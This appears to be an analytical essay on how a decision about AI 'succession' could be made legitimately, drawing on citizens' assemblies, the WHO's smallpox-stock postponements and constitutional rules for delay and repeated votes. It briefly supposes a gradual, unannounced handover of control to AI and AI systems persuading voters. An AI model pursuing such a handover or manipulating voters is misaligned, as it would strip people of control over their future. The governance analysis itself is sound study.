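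If opponents of a proposal refuse invitations more often than supporters, a minority view can win a majority in the assembly. Suppose 45 percent of humanity favours succession, and 12 percent of supporters accept their invitations but only 8 percent of opponents do. Of those who accept, 55 percent will be in favour. An assembly of 100 drawn at random from them would have a majority for succession 82 percent of the time, and an assembly of 1,000 would have one 99.9 percent of the time. The larger assembly is more likely to have the wrong majority because its makeup will usually be closer to that of the biased pool.

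Landemore replies that organisers can correct much of this with quotas, payment and childcare, and that elected parliaments are far less representative. She is right about parliaments, but quotas, like the 2021 assembly's second lottery, miss whatever organisers do not measure. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, an online essay, compares a representative body to a map, whose maker has to decide which features to leave out. Education and age are easy to match, but an assembly on succession would also need the right mix of religious beliefs, attitudes to death and trust in technology. Landemore also mentions making service compulsory, as it is for juries. This would help within a country, but the 2021 assembly's reliance on willing acquaintances of local hosts suggests that no world authority could enforce it.

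Biased evidence causes a similar error. Chance differences between members partly cancel out as the assembly grows, but a misleading briefing affects everyone who reads it, so a larger assembly would give a more precise result without removing the bias. Letting members choose their own experts would reduce the organisers' influence. Landemore and her colleagues planned to do this in a Connecticut assembly on property taxes, where the organising committee was to hand over its votes to the members in July 2026. Members who chose their own experts would still depend on who was available, and in a debate about succession many of those experts would work for AI companies.

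Deliberation is meant to change people's views. A good sample shows what the public thinks before the first session, but after weeks together it shows what its members think. The political scientist James Fishkin interprets the later result as what the whole public would think if it could deliberate under good conditions. Nobody can check this directly, because the whole public never deliberates that way. Landemore cites experiments in which members learned a great deal and changed their minds because of arguments, while Achen points to decades of research on groupthink in juries and committees. If members' support for succession rose from 40 to 70 percent, that would be good evidence that other people should hear what the members had heard, but it would not show that the other eight billion had agreed.

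### British Columbia, Ireland and France

Governments have set up hundreds of assemblies but have rarely let one decide. In *Policy by the People*, a 2026 review of Landemore's latest book, Porter still wants to see a clearly successful assembly with the final say on a pressing national question.

| Assembly | Members | Who had the final say | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 | 160 citizens | Voters, with a 60% threshold | 58% voted for a new electoral system in 2005, so it failed |
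| Ireland, 2012–14 | 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair | Voters | 62% approved same-sex marriage in 2015 |
| Ireland, 2016–18 | 99 citizens and a chair | Voters | 66% removed the constitutional ban on abortion in 2018 |
| France, 2019–20 | 150 citizens | President and parliament | Many climate measures became law in weaker forms |

British Columbia's assembly came closest to controlling the agenda, because the government had promised a referendum on any new electoral system it proposed. Members supported their proposal by 146 votes to 7. In the 2005 referendum, it won in 77 of the province's 79 electoral districts, which met one of the two requirements for passage, but it missed the other, 60 percent of all votes. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39 percent voted for it. Achen takes the second result more seriously because the first campaign received so little publicity. In both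 referendums, public support was far below the 95 percent support in the assembly.

Ireland is the most commonly cited success. Its constitution can only be amended by referendum, so the assemblies could only recommend changes. Achen objects that polls already showed majorities for both reforms, and that politicians used the assemblies to avoid blame for defying the Catholic Church. Landemore answers that if politicians did not dare to act without an assembly, the assemblies made a difference. Her answer is convincing evidence that they were useful, but it doesn't support giving them binding power, since the voters decided. Voters have also rejected amendments that came out of an assembly. In March 2024 they voted down two that followed a later assembly on gender equality, with 68 and 74 percent voting no, although the government had changed the wording.

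In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to send the climate convention's proposals "without filter" to a referendum, a parliamentary vote or direct regulation. He rejected three of the 149 almost at once, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. For instance, members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. In a 2022 reply, Landemore says that at least a quarter of the recommendations became law, while Porter says almost all did. The counts differ partly because whether a weakened proposal still counts is a matter of judgment. The members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

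The climate assembly's members could have asked for a referendum on their main policies but chose not to. Landemore told Chwalisz that hostile comments on social media had convinced them they would lose, although polls found majority support for 13 of the 14 main proposals. This shows that people chosen to resemble the public can badly misjudge what the public thinks. An assembly on succession might also underestimate public support for its proposals, or overestimate it.

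### Proposals on genome editing and AI

Two proposals for global assemblies concern technologies that could permanently change human life, and neither assembly's decisions would be binding. In *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*, Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020) proposed an assembly on technologies that alter the DNA of people, animals and plants. At least 100 people from around the world would meet for a week or more, question experts and campaigners, and consider whether there should be global principles for regulating the field. Without them, scientists could take experiments banned in one country to another with weaker rules.

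The assembly's report would have no legal force. Dryzek and colleagues describe it as a first draft of informed global public opinion, which the World Health Organization and national governments could use. They would convene further assemblies, with new members, as the science changed, so no single group of 100 would make the final judgement. At the time, CRISPR Medicine News' *genome editing must be democratised say leading scientists and practitioners* reported that the organisers were still looking for partners and money.

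The Citizens' Track on AI Governance is a campaign to bring public deliberation into international talks on AI. Its supporters include the Iswe Foundation, which convened the second global assembly on climate, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They launched a white paper at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Its main request, as Davies summarises it in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, is for "docking points" where officials would have to hear and consider assemblies' conclusions.

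Before the meeting, Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, had asked the UN for several specific things:

- the scientific panel on AI should address gaps in the evidence about public attitudes;
- the Dialogue should identify questions that need wider debate and invite local assemblies to report back in 2027;
- affected communities should help to check whether governments keep their commitments;
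- later sessions should consider giving a transnational civic assembly influence over the agenda and a place on it;
- organisers should track what happened to the public's suggestions and tell the people who made them.

The campaign has plenty of examples to draw on. University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* describes a case book of more than 80 public exercises on AI over five years, with over 200,000 participants. In one of them, more than 1,000 British school students discussed AI in class, and Davies reports that the government changed its standards for AI in schools as a result. (AI companies have also run deliberations of their own.)

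Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026), by an organiser at the non-profit that acts as secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI campaign, reported in July that the campaign's next steps had no dedicated budget. The goal was for hundreds of community assemblies to feed into the next Dialogue, which the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. In September the campaign was holding workshops to design a toolkit for the assemblies.

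Hundreds of local meetings could reach people whom a single assembly of 100 would miss, including people who don't use the internet. They would not be a random sample of humanity, because only communities with willing organisers would take part. This matters little for collecting experiences and questions, but it would matter a great deal if anyone counted the meetings as votes. The transnational assembly could use a proper lottery, but it would advise a Dialogue that itself has no power to make rules.

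### Could an assembly have only a veto?

An assembly could instead have the power to block or delay succession, but not to approve it on its own. Succession would then need both the assembly's agreement and approval from another body with a better claim to speak for everyone. Landemore and Tang have proposed a broadly similar world assembly that could slow the most advanced AI development.

A later assembly could lift a mistaken veto, but nobody could correct a mistaken approval, so the two powers should be treated differently. Lafont's objection is also weaker against a veto, because supporters of succession would still have to defer to strangers but could spend the delay trying to persuade everyone else.

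American juries, whose members are chosen partly by lot, can already prevent an irreversible act, an execution, much more easily than they can authorise one. In most states with the death penalty, a court can impose it only if all twelve jurors agree. Other courts then review a death sentence for years, while a jury's refusal to impose one is normally final.

One objection is that a few dozen people could block what billions want. If lifting the veto took two thirds of a 100-member assembly, 34 members could keep it in place. But if 90 percent of humanity wanted succession, a random assembly would almost never include 34 opponents. A veto would then probably mean that refusals to serve had distorted the membership, or that the evidence had changed members' minds. Distorted membership would be a reason to draw another assembly, while a change of mind would be a reason for everyone else to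 hear the evidence before going further.

A veto that lasted forever would still give one small group too much power over later generations. It would be fairer to let the veto expire unless a new assembly renewed it, but each new draw adds another chance of an unrepresentative assembly. Suppose 45 percent of humanity favours succession, a new assembly of 100 meets every year, and a simple majority can lift the veto. Each assembly has a 13 percent chance of containing a majority in favour, so the chance of at least one such assembly in ten years is about 76 percent. With 1,000 members, the ten-year risk falls below 1 percent. With a two-thirds rule for lifting the veto, it falls below one in 10,000 even for an assembly of 100.

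The higher threshold would also make corruption harder. A proposal with 45 sincere supporters needs six more votes to reach 51, but 22 more to reach 67. A large company or a government could still easily bribe or threaten 22 people, so organisers would have to protect members and perhaps keep their names secret until afterwards.

The veto would be useless if nobody had to seek the assembly's approval first. Because a handover could happen gradually, without anyone calling it a succession decision, the assembly would need the right to take up a case without being asked and to stop a system before deployment. It would also need access to the companies' technical records and a way to enforce a refusal.

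Even then, companies might claim that humanity has consented because there is no veto. The assembly's founding rules would need to specify that lifting a veto does not count as approval, and that succession remains forbidden until the other body approves it.

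## Why have states kept postponing the destruction of the last smallpox virus?

Governments have been deliberating together for forty years about whether to destroy the last known samples of variola, the virus that causes smallpox. Destroying them would be irreversible. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the samples, which are frozen but would be infectious if someone thawed them correctly. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century alone, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026).

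The World Health Assembly, in which every WHO member has one vote, decides whether to destroy the last stocks of smallpox virus. Since 1996 it has held that they should be destroyed, but it has repeatedly postponed the date.

### From eradication to a deadline

The Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980, less than three years after the last natural case. It also endorsed a plan to keep the virus in as few places as possible. By the mid-1980s, according to a history in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999), all known stocks were in two centres, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a Russian institute. The Russian stock is now at Koltsovo in Siberia. In 1986 a WHO expert committee recommended destroying the remaining stocks.

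A later committee proposed destroying the virus by 31 December 1993. Scientists objected that they might still need it, and the date passed. The committee then suggested 30 June 1995, but WHO's Executive Board, which prepares the Assembly's business, put off considering the proposal.

In 1996 the Assembly recommended destroying the virus on 30 June 1999, the best-known deadline, but on the condition that it would take another decision before anyone did so. India Environment Portal's *Executing a killer* (1996) had noted that variola might become the first life form that people officially and deliberately exterminated. The Independent's *World to be rid of smallpox 'by 2000'* reported that the United States had wanted an earlier date but gave way to governments that wanted more research.

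Members were supposed to use the three years to build a broader consensus. Early in 1998 WHO asked all 191 of them for their views on destroying the virus. Of the 79 that replied, 74 favoured destruction, one opposed it and four were undecided. Those 74 were 94 percent of the members that replied but only 39 percent of the full membership.

### How the deadline disappeared

When WHO's expert committee met again in January 1999, five members wanted to destroy the virus on schedule, two wanted to destroy it eventually and review the matter in five years, and two wanted to keep it. The secretariat drafted a resolution under which the laboratories would start destroying their stocks by 30 June and finish by the end of the year. The United States had supported destruction, but in April President Clinton decided to keep the American stock. Russia also wanted to keep its own.

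The Assembly did not adopt the draft. According to WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (1999), the Assembly noted that members lacked consensus and repeated that the stocks should be destroyed. But it let both laboratories keep them until "not later than 2002" for research on drugs, vaccines and the virus.

That permission had an end date, so anyone who wanted to keep the virus longer would have to persuade the Assembly to act again. In 2002 they did, and the Assembly removed the end date. The World Health Assembly's resolution, *Smallpox eradication* (2002), authorises "further, temporary, retention" and provides for a new destruction date once research results allow members to reach consensus on one. From then on, governments that wanted to destroy the virus needed everybody's agreement, and without it the virus would be kept.

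| Year | What happened | When destruction or the next decision was due |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | WHO committee recommends destruction | 31 December 1993 |
| 1994 | Committee proposes a later date | 30 June 1995 |
| 1996 | Assembly recommends destruction, after one more decision | 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | Assembly allows temporary retention | 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Assembly allows further temporary retention | When members can agree |
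| 2007 | Assembly asks for a major review | 2011 |
| 2011 | Members cannot agree | 2014 |
| 2014 | Members cannot agree | No date |
| 2016 | Assembly asks experts what research still needs the virus | 2019 |
| 2019 | Assembly sets no destruction date | No date |
| 2024 | Members support more research | 2029 or sooner |

In 2005 both holders asked for more time, and scientists were seeking permission for experiments that would alter the virus's genes (Tanne, *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus*, 2005). This alarmed many governments. Two years later African states proposed 30 June 2010 as a new destruction date, according to the campaigning organisation Third World Network. The Assembly banned genetic engineering of the virus. But it postponed the decision on a date until 2011 (CIDRAP News, *WHO postpones smallpox virus destruction by 4 years*, 2007).

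### The vote that never took place

The 2011 session is the best documented. *WHA defers to 2014 decision on smallpox virus stocks destruction* (Lim, 2011) describes it for Third World Network, which wanted the virus destroyed. The United States proposed keeping the stocks and reporting back in five years. Iran, speaking for 22 countries, replied that "enough is enough" and that the Assembly should set a date for destroying them.

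Of the countries that spoke or had a delegate speak for them, about 60 supported keeping the virus for the time being and about 30 wanted to set a date for destroying it, so the Americans might have won a vote. Lim attributes some of that support to heavy pressure on governments, up to heads of state. That pressure may be why Iran wanted any vote to be by secret ballot, which would have let a small country vote against the United States without the US government knowing.

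Faced with the threat of a vote, fifty countries held closed talks for more than five hours but failed to agree. Switzerland suggested returning to the subject in 2014, Thailand in 2013 and Kenya in 2012. The Assembly chose 2014. The postponement let the United States keep the virus, and campaigners could say that they had stopped the American resolution.

A vote would have had its own problems, since the majority had probably changed at least once. In 1998 nearly every government that replied to WHO wanted the virus destroyed, while in 2011 most that took a position wanted delay. Whichever year the Assembly had voted, the losing side could reasonably have asked for another vote later, but a later vote could have changed the outcome only if the Assembly had first chosen delay, because destruction can't be undone.

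### After the 2024 Assembly

WHO's web page on its current expert committee, *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, states that the 2024 Assembly "endorsed the continuing retention" of the virus. This endorsement seems to have consisted of what delegates said in the debate. According to WHO's *Progress reports* (2025), members noted that the research had helped in mpox emergencies and should continue. The People's Health Movement, a network of activists that tracks the Assembly, lists no resolution or decision on smallpox from that session. The Assembly has never withdrawn its view that the stocks should eventually be destroyed, but it no longer has a plan for destroying them.

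The American withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). The 2007 resolution requires WHO to inspect both laboratories every two years and publish the reports without sensitive details (WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*). When President Trump announced the withdrawal, health experts feared it would end the inspections in Atlanta. Thomas Frieden, a former head of the CDC, added that Americans could inspect the Russian laboratory only if the United States belonged to WHO (Talk With Rattan's *Trump’s W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025)).

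The first of these fears has not come true so far. Inspectors visited the Atlanta laboratory from 27 April to 1 May 2026, three months after the withdrawal. WHO (2026) reported that the laboratory met international standards and needed no immediate corrections, though WHO asked for a follow-up plan. Inspectors had visited the Russian laboratory in November 2025.

But the United States now admits WHO inspectors as a courtesy, and the next visit is not due until 2028. Even WHO membership did not guarantee that inspections happened on time. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to the Russian site between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap of more than four and a half years that included the COVID-19 pandemic.

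Unless it rejoins the World Health Organization, the United States will have no vote when the subject comes up again in 2029. Its absence might help supporters of destruction pass a resolution, but make it much harder to get the United States to carry it out.

### What the virus is still good for

The two holders mainly argue that others may also have the virus. In 2014, workers at a US government facility found 16 old vials, six of which contained live variola, including a previously unrecorded strain (WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019)). According to a US intelligence assessment, Russia probably keeps a secret military supply. Countries stopped vaccinating the public decades ago, so an outbreak could spread quickly. Nobody can test a smallpox drug on patients, because there are none, and researchers say experiments with the real virus are the nearest substitute.

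The research helped produce tecovirimat, which the United States approved in 2018 as the first drug for smallpox. That autumn, most members of WHO's committee thought that live virus was still needed to develop new drugs but not new vaccines, apart from vaccine studies already approved. They were divided on whether diagnostic tests still required it.

Supporters also cite mpox, a related disease with almost 125,000 confirmed cases in 128 countries between 2022 and 2024, but it is a weaker reason to keep the virus than it seems. The vaccines against mpox come from vaccinia, a milder relative of the smallpox virus, and two trials reported in 2024 found that the smallpox drug tecovirimat did not heal patients' sores faster than a placebo. The best remaining reason to keep variola is to develop drugs against smallpox itself.

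Russia has also argued for caution. Its envoy told other governments at the 2011 session that "destruction will be irreversible", the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. On this argument, keeping the virus is valuable because governments can still choose to destroy it later.

### The case for the autoclave

Destroying a laboratory's stock of smallpox virus removes the risk that it will leak. Janet Parker, the last person to die of smallpox, caught it after the disease had disappeared from nature. She was a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, who died in 1978, and the virus almost certainly came from a laboratory in the building where she worked. Security is far better now, but inspectors of the Atlanta laboratory have still recommended scores of improvements.

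GMWatch's *Open letter on destruction of small pox virus stocks*, which campaigners circulated before the 2011 session, argues that further research adds to this danger without serving any essential purpose. An independent group that WHO asked to review the research in 2010 came to a similar view of its value, and thought that regulators could approve new drugs without tests on live variola. A second review, by scientists, was more favourable to keeping the virus, but Lim points out that researchers who had worked with the American or Russian programme wrote or co-wrote every chapter of it. Those ties are a good reason to give the independent group's opinion more weight, though they don't make the researchers wrong, and few other people know the virus as well.

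The possibility of hidden stocks does not clearly favour keeping the official ones. Doctors eradicated smallpox with a vaccine that did not require the smallpox virus, and countries still have hundreds of millions of doses. Donald Henderson, who led the eradication campaign, argued that destruction would also help against hidden stocks, because anyone later found with the virus would have no excuse.

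Keeping the virus also raises a question of fairness. An outbreak would threaten everyone, and poor countries would probably wait longest for vaccines and drugs, yet the United States and Russia hold the virus and their scientists do the research. Russia's predecessor, the Soviet Union, had prepared smallpox as a weapon. Thailand reminded the 2011 Assembly that the stocks belong to WHO and not to either country. Iran wanted every country to have access to the results of the research, as the Assembly had promised in 2002.

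Arguments about vaccines and fairness now seem to favor destroying the virus, while arguments about drugs seem to favor keeping it. How someone weighs these arguments depends largely on how likely they think it is that a hidden stock exists, and nobody outside a few intelligence agencies has much evidence about that.

### Why two countries could stop everyone else

WHO has no power to enter a laboratory and destroy its smallpox samples. The World Health Assembly can only recommend destruction, and the two countries that hold the virus decide whether to comply. Either country could keep the virus in existence by itself. Each also had a reason not to go first, since a country that destroyed its own samples would be trusting its rival to do the same.

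Destruction has gone smoothly when the holder was willing. In January 2014 South Africa destroyed its copies of fragments of the virus's DNA in front of WHO staff and other witnesses, and American officials later did the same with the forgotten vials. The procedure has been ready since 1994, and in 1999 the experts recommended that heads of state sign the certificates.

Nobody could force the holders to destroy the virus, because they controlled the freezers. The Assembly also rarely tried to outvote them, which had more to do with its habit of deciding by consensus. When members disagreed, storage simply continued. This worked against the United States in 1996, when it wanted the virus destroyed sooner, and in its favour from 1999, when it wanted to keep the virus.

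The choice of experts also contributed to the delay. The old committee had to advise on whether to destroy the virus, and a majority of its members always favoured doing so. In 1999 the Assembly asked for a new group to establish what research, if any, was needed before destruction. In 2018 its members wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat. The United States approved one, brincidofovir, in 2021, and in November 2024 the committee recommended developing more. Resistance to tecovirimat in a few mpox patients is a good reason to want more drugs, but a committee asked what research is still needed will nearly always find a good reason for more.

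Review dates made each postponement easier to accept. Governments that wanted the virus destroyed got a promise to discuss it again in three or five years, which was less embarrassing than a defeat. The holders also accepted inspections and the ban on genetic engineering, and they submit their experiments to WHO, which can refuse permission. These concessions are a real achievement for a body without enforcement powers, and they might have been lost if the Assembly had pushed the holders into open defiance.

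### When destruction stopped being final

While the Assembly was waiting, scientists learned to build viruses in the laboratory. A Canadian team made horsepox, a relative of smallpox. WHO's committee heard about the work in 2016, the public learned of it in 2017, and a journal published it in January 2018. An expert group had warned in 2015 that such technology was increasing the risk of smallpox returning. WHO forbids anyone to make variola, the smallpox virus, this way, but the horsepox work suggested that destroying the two remaining stocks might not end access to the virus.

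This weakens both sides' arguments. Russia's warning that destruction is irreversible is less persuasive if scientists could recreate the virus for some vital purpose. Destroying the samples also removes less of the danger if a criminal could recreate it. The drugs and vaccines become more valuable whether or not the samples are destroyed.

Destroying the virus in 1986, when experts first advised it, might have put variola beyond anyone's reach, apart from hidden stocks. People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*, a comment for the 2024 Assembly, argues that destruction in 1996 would have prevented this new risk because nobody had sequenced the virus yet. That date is too late, since scientists in 1996 were already confident that they had the full genetic sequence, which was one reason they felt able to give up the virus. As the postponements continued, the Assembly could no longer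 be sure that destroying the two remaining collections of samples would destroy smallpox.

### Freezers and data centres

A decision about succession could become moot in the same way if a gradual handover to AI began while governments were still debating it.

Postponing the destruction of the smallpox virus was unusually easy, and took little more than a meeting every few years. The samples are in two known buildings, and inspectors can check both within two weeks. No company would make a fortune by using them before a competitor did. If every government forgot about the subject for a decade, the samples would stay where they are. AI development, by contrast, happens at many companies in many places and continues unless someone stops it, so postponing succession would take constant enforcement.

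In both cases, the wording of a postponement determines what happens if states deadlock. Suppose states banned the development of AI systems that could replace humanity. A deadlock would lift the ban if it had an end date, as in the 1999 resolution, but preserve it if it lasted until members agreed to end it, as in the 2002 resolution. Supporters and opponents of AI succession would therefore both have good reason to fight over that clause.

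The United States and China have power over AI similar to that of the two holders over the smallpox virus. But when a holder ignored the Assembly, the virus only stayed in storage, whereas a government that ignored a ban on succession could bring succession about, and that would be irreversible.

The larger difference is that succession would remove the people who might regret it. If the Assembly destroyed variola and later regretted it, researchers would have lost a useful tool, but everyone would still be there to find another. Destroying the virus would also remove a danger to people, while waiting leaves that danger in place.

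Forty years of hesitation over smallpox are weak evidence that states would hesitate over succession. States delayed destroying the virus largely because two powerful governments found it useful and wanted to keep it. If powerful governments came to find succession useful, the same motive would push them to go ahead.

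## Do delays and repeated votes make an irreversible decision legitimate?

Succession would be irreversible, so people would have to reconsider the decision before carrying it out. Many constitutions address a milder version of this problem by requiring lawmakers to wait and then vote again.

### Two votes with an election in between

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, can change the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with a general election between the two votes. *The Instrument of Government* (2024), the country's main constitutional law, also requires at least nine months between the day a proposal first reaches the chamber and the election, unless five sixths of the Committee on the Constitution agree to an exception. According to the Riksdag's *Vilande grundlagsändringar* (2026), the procedure protects democracy by leaving time for reflection.

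Unlike a delay alone, the election lets voters replace the members who passed a proposal before it comes up for confirmation. A third of the members can also force a referendum on election day. The proposal is defeated if No votes outnumber Yes votes and exceed half of the valid votes cast in the election. Sweden has never held such a referendum.

Until now, each of the two votes has needed only a majority of those voting. In November 2026 the Riksdag gave final approval to a stricter rule by 284 votes to 61 (Teige, *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards*, 2026). From April 2027 the first vote will need at least half of all members and the second will need two thirds (Riksdag, *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)*, 2026). The reform would have passed under its own rule, since 284 is 81 percent of the 349 members. Putting the higher threshold on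 the second vote would also make sense for succession, because only the last vote is irreversible.

But an election does not guarantee that anyone reconsiders. A week after that reform, the Riksdag confirmed amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association. It had first approved them on 20 May, less than six months earlier (Riksdag, *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association*, 2026). In *The severe attacks on the Swedish constitution the last week*, Brandt (2026) complains that parliament changed the constitution while the parties were still negotiating over who would govern, and asks where the public debate was. Brandt opposed some of the changes, but the complaint has some merit. People choose a party for its policies on taxes, schools and much else, so an election gives them a chance to reject an amendment but doesn't make them think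 about it.

Denmark's procedure makes the amendment harder to overlook. After two parliaments have passed the same text with an election in between, voters decide on it in a referendum within six months. It passes if the Yes votes are a majority of the votes cast and come from at least 40 percent of everyone entitled to vote. The required share was 45 percent in 1939, when a new constitution won 92 percent of the votes but fell about 11,800 votes short because turnout was only 49 percent. Apart from changes in its first fifteen years or so, Denmark has amended its 1849 constitution only four times, most recently in 1953, according to *The Constitution* (2020).

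A rule this strict can leave a country with outdated laws, but that would matter much less for succession. Denmark's rule is probably the best existing model. It requires approval by two successive parliaments and then by a referendum, in which a minimum share of the electorate must vote in favour. Applying it to the whole world would require either an elected world parliament or several world referendums held years apart.

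### Waiting for passions to cool

In *Explaining social behavior*, the social theorist Jon Elster observes that emotions tend to fade quickly, so anything that stops people from acting at once may prevent a mistake. Governments rely on this when they make people wait before important decisions. For example, Oregon's assisted-dying law, which took effect in 1997, required patients to ask for the drugs twice, at least fifteen days apart, and once more in writing.

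A vote on succession could easily come at an emotional moment. People might be in awe of a new AI system, or terrified by a war it promised to end, and a year's wait would help with both. In a 1995 article on how countries write constitutions, Elster distinguishes between sudden passions, standing passions and self-interest. Delay does little about the last two. Someone with a settled contempt for humanity would probably still have it ten years later, and a company that stood to profit from succession would still want it.

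It is also unclear who would adopt such a rule. Elster predicted that a parliament writing a constitution would avoid making future amendments depend on a referendum or on two successive parliaments, since either would limit its own power. He found this to be true of the new constitutions in Eastern Europe after 1989, with Romania as a partial exception. A body that already had the power to approve succession would have the same reason to avoid a delay. Its founders would therefore have to impose the delay when they set it up, and they might not succeed. The American convention of 1787 had instructions to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation, but it wrote a new constitution instead.

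Supporters of such rules often compare them to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2009) discusses the view that a people uses its constitution to protect itself from its own predictable mistakes. Elster later decided that he had taken the comparison too seriously, partly because the historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others.

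A waiting period for succession would bind others, including people not yet born who might want to go ahead sooner. But it is easier to defend than most attempts to bind later generations, because they could still choose succession once the wait was over.

### Asked again only after a No

Ireland has twice rejected a European Union treaty in a referendum and then approved it in another.

| Treaty | First vote | Second vote |
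|---|---|---|
| Nice | June 2001: 54% No, on 35% turnout | October 2002: 63% Yes, on 49% turnout |
| Lisbon | June 2008: 53% No, on 53% turnout | October 2009: 67% Yes, on 59% turnout |

The government had reasons for asking again. Before the second Nice vote it added a ban on joining a common European defence to the proposed amendment. Before the second Lisbon vote it obtained guarantees on neutrality, tax and abortion, and a promise that every country would keep its own member of the European Commission. More people voted the second time in both cases, so the later results have a fair claim to be the better evidence of what the Irish wanted. (The 2008 financial crisis may have changed more minds about Lisbon than the guarantees did.)

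But nobody held another vote after a Yes, so supporters of the treaties needed to win only once. Suppose a proposal that people do not really want has a 10 percent chance of passing in any one vote, through bad luck or a misleading campaign. If its supporters can keep trying until it passes, the chance rises to 19 percent over two votes and 65 percent over ten.

The Irish could accept this because their approval was not final. The Lisbon Treaty set out how a country can leave the European Union, and Britain later used that procedure. A Yes to succession would be final, so further votes would have to follow each Yes, whereas Ireland voted again after a No. Supporters should still be able to ask again after a No, since people may have good reasons to change their minds, but the series of votes would then have to start over.

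### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should develop wild land that it could never restore. They showed that comparing the average benefits of development and preservation makes development look better than it is. Waiting has an extra benefit because people may learn something that changes their minds, and they can use what they learn only if the land is still there. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. The conclusion applies even to someone who cares only about the average outcome and doesn't mind risk.

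Suppose an irreversible act has a 70 percent chance of gaining 10 units of value and a 30 percent chance of losing 15. Acting now gains an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15, or 2.5 units, which is better than never acting. If people wait until they know which outcome the act would have, they can act only if it would gain value, and the average gain rises to 0.7 × 10, or 7 units. Waiting is therefore better than acting now as long as the delay itself loses less than 4.5 units.

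This assumes that waiting reveals the truth. If the research people do in the meantime is correct only 80 percent of the time in either case, waiting has an average value of 4.7, and is worthwhile only if the delay reduces that value by less than 2.2. If the research is correct only 60 percent of the time, waiting adds no value, because the act would have a slightly positive average value even after a discouraging answer, so people would go ahead whatever the research found.

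The value of postponing succession therefore depends on what people could learn in the meantime. They might find out whether AI systems have experiences, or whether such systems keep their goals over decades, but they could not observe what happens after humans permanently lose control. Waiting might leave the most important uncertainty unresolved, which would be a reason to keep refusing succession rather than to go ahead when the waiting period ends.

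Waiting also preserves the choice only if people stay in control. Lukas Gloor makes a related point about human extinction in an article excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, an online collection. He thinks some altruists give too much weight to the argument that preventing extinction has high option value because wiser descendants can decide what to do with the future. If careful and compassionate people end up in charge, he argues, they will avoid most of the bad outcomes anyway. He sees a greater danger that events will pass a point of no return by accident. A delay before a vote on succession would face the same danger.

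### The arithmetic of repeated votes

Suppose a vote has a 10 percent chance of approving succession when well-informed people would have rejected it. If succession must pass three votes, and their errors are independent, this reduces the chance of a wrongful approval to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

But errors are rarely independent. A false forecast that every expert believes could mislead voters every time, and so could persuasion by AI systems. Suppose such causes account for half of the original 10 percent risk, so that there is a 5 percent chance that every vote goes wrong. Otherwise, each vote independently has about a 5.3 percent chance of going wrong, which keeps the total risk for a single vote at 10 percent. Three votes then reduce the risk only to about 5 percent, and more votes cannot bring it below 5 percent.

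Each extra vote also makes it harder to approve a proposal that deserves approval. If three votes are required and each independently has a 90 percent chance of approving such a proposal, the chance that all three approve it is 73 percent.

| Approvals required | Wrongful approval, if errors are independent | Wrongful approval, if half the risk is lasting | Rightful approval, if votes are independent |
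|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 59% |

When half the risk of error comes from a lasting cause, a second vote provides nearly all the benefit of repeated voting. Organisers would achieve more by removing that cause than by adding a third or a fifth vote. With two votes, reducing the chance of a lasting error from 5 percent to 1 percent would lower the total risk from 5.3 percent to about 1.3 percent. They could do this by bringing in new experts before the second vote and keeping interested AI systems out of the campaign, although both would be hard to do worldwide.

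Requiring identical wording in both votes, as Sweden does, means that any misleading wording will mislead people both times. But if organisers improve the wording between votes, voters will not have approved the same thing twice. For an irreversible decision, it would be safer to treat any change of wording as a new proposal and start again.

Allowing the count to start again after a No vote also weakens the protection. If a vote takes place every year, with an independent 10 percent chance of a mistaken Yes, the chance of three in a row at some point in a century is about 8 percent. With a vote every ten years, it is about 0.7 percent. Longer gaps also give people more time to discover what misled them, which this calculation leaves out.

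It is hard to judge from experience how long the gaps should be. Many democratic constitutions regulate the timing of amendments, but Albert (2019), in *Temporal Limitations in Constitutional Amendment*, calls the subject understudied.

### Centuries of reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a much longer delay, called the long reflection, to consider what humanity values. It would begin only after people had reduced the risk of their own destruction to almost nothing, and would come before any step as permanent as settling the galaxy. According to the EA Forum wiki entry *Long reflection*, Ord wrote of "centuries (or more)", while MacAskill has mentioned a million years.

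In an interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill points out that Aristotle defended slavery even though he was brilliant and cared deeply about morality. MacAskill thinks people today probably hold beliefs that will look just as bad. He argues that if civilisation might last for billions of years, spending 10,000 years finding those mistakes is like a person taking a few minutes to think before choosing a career.

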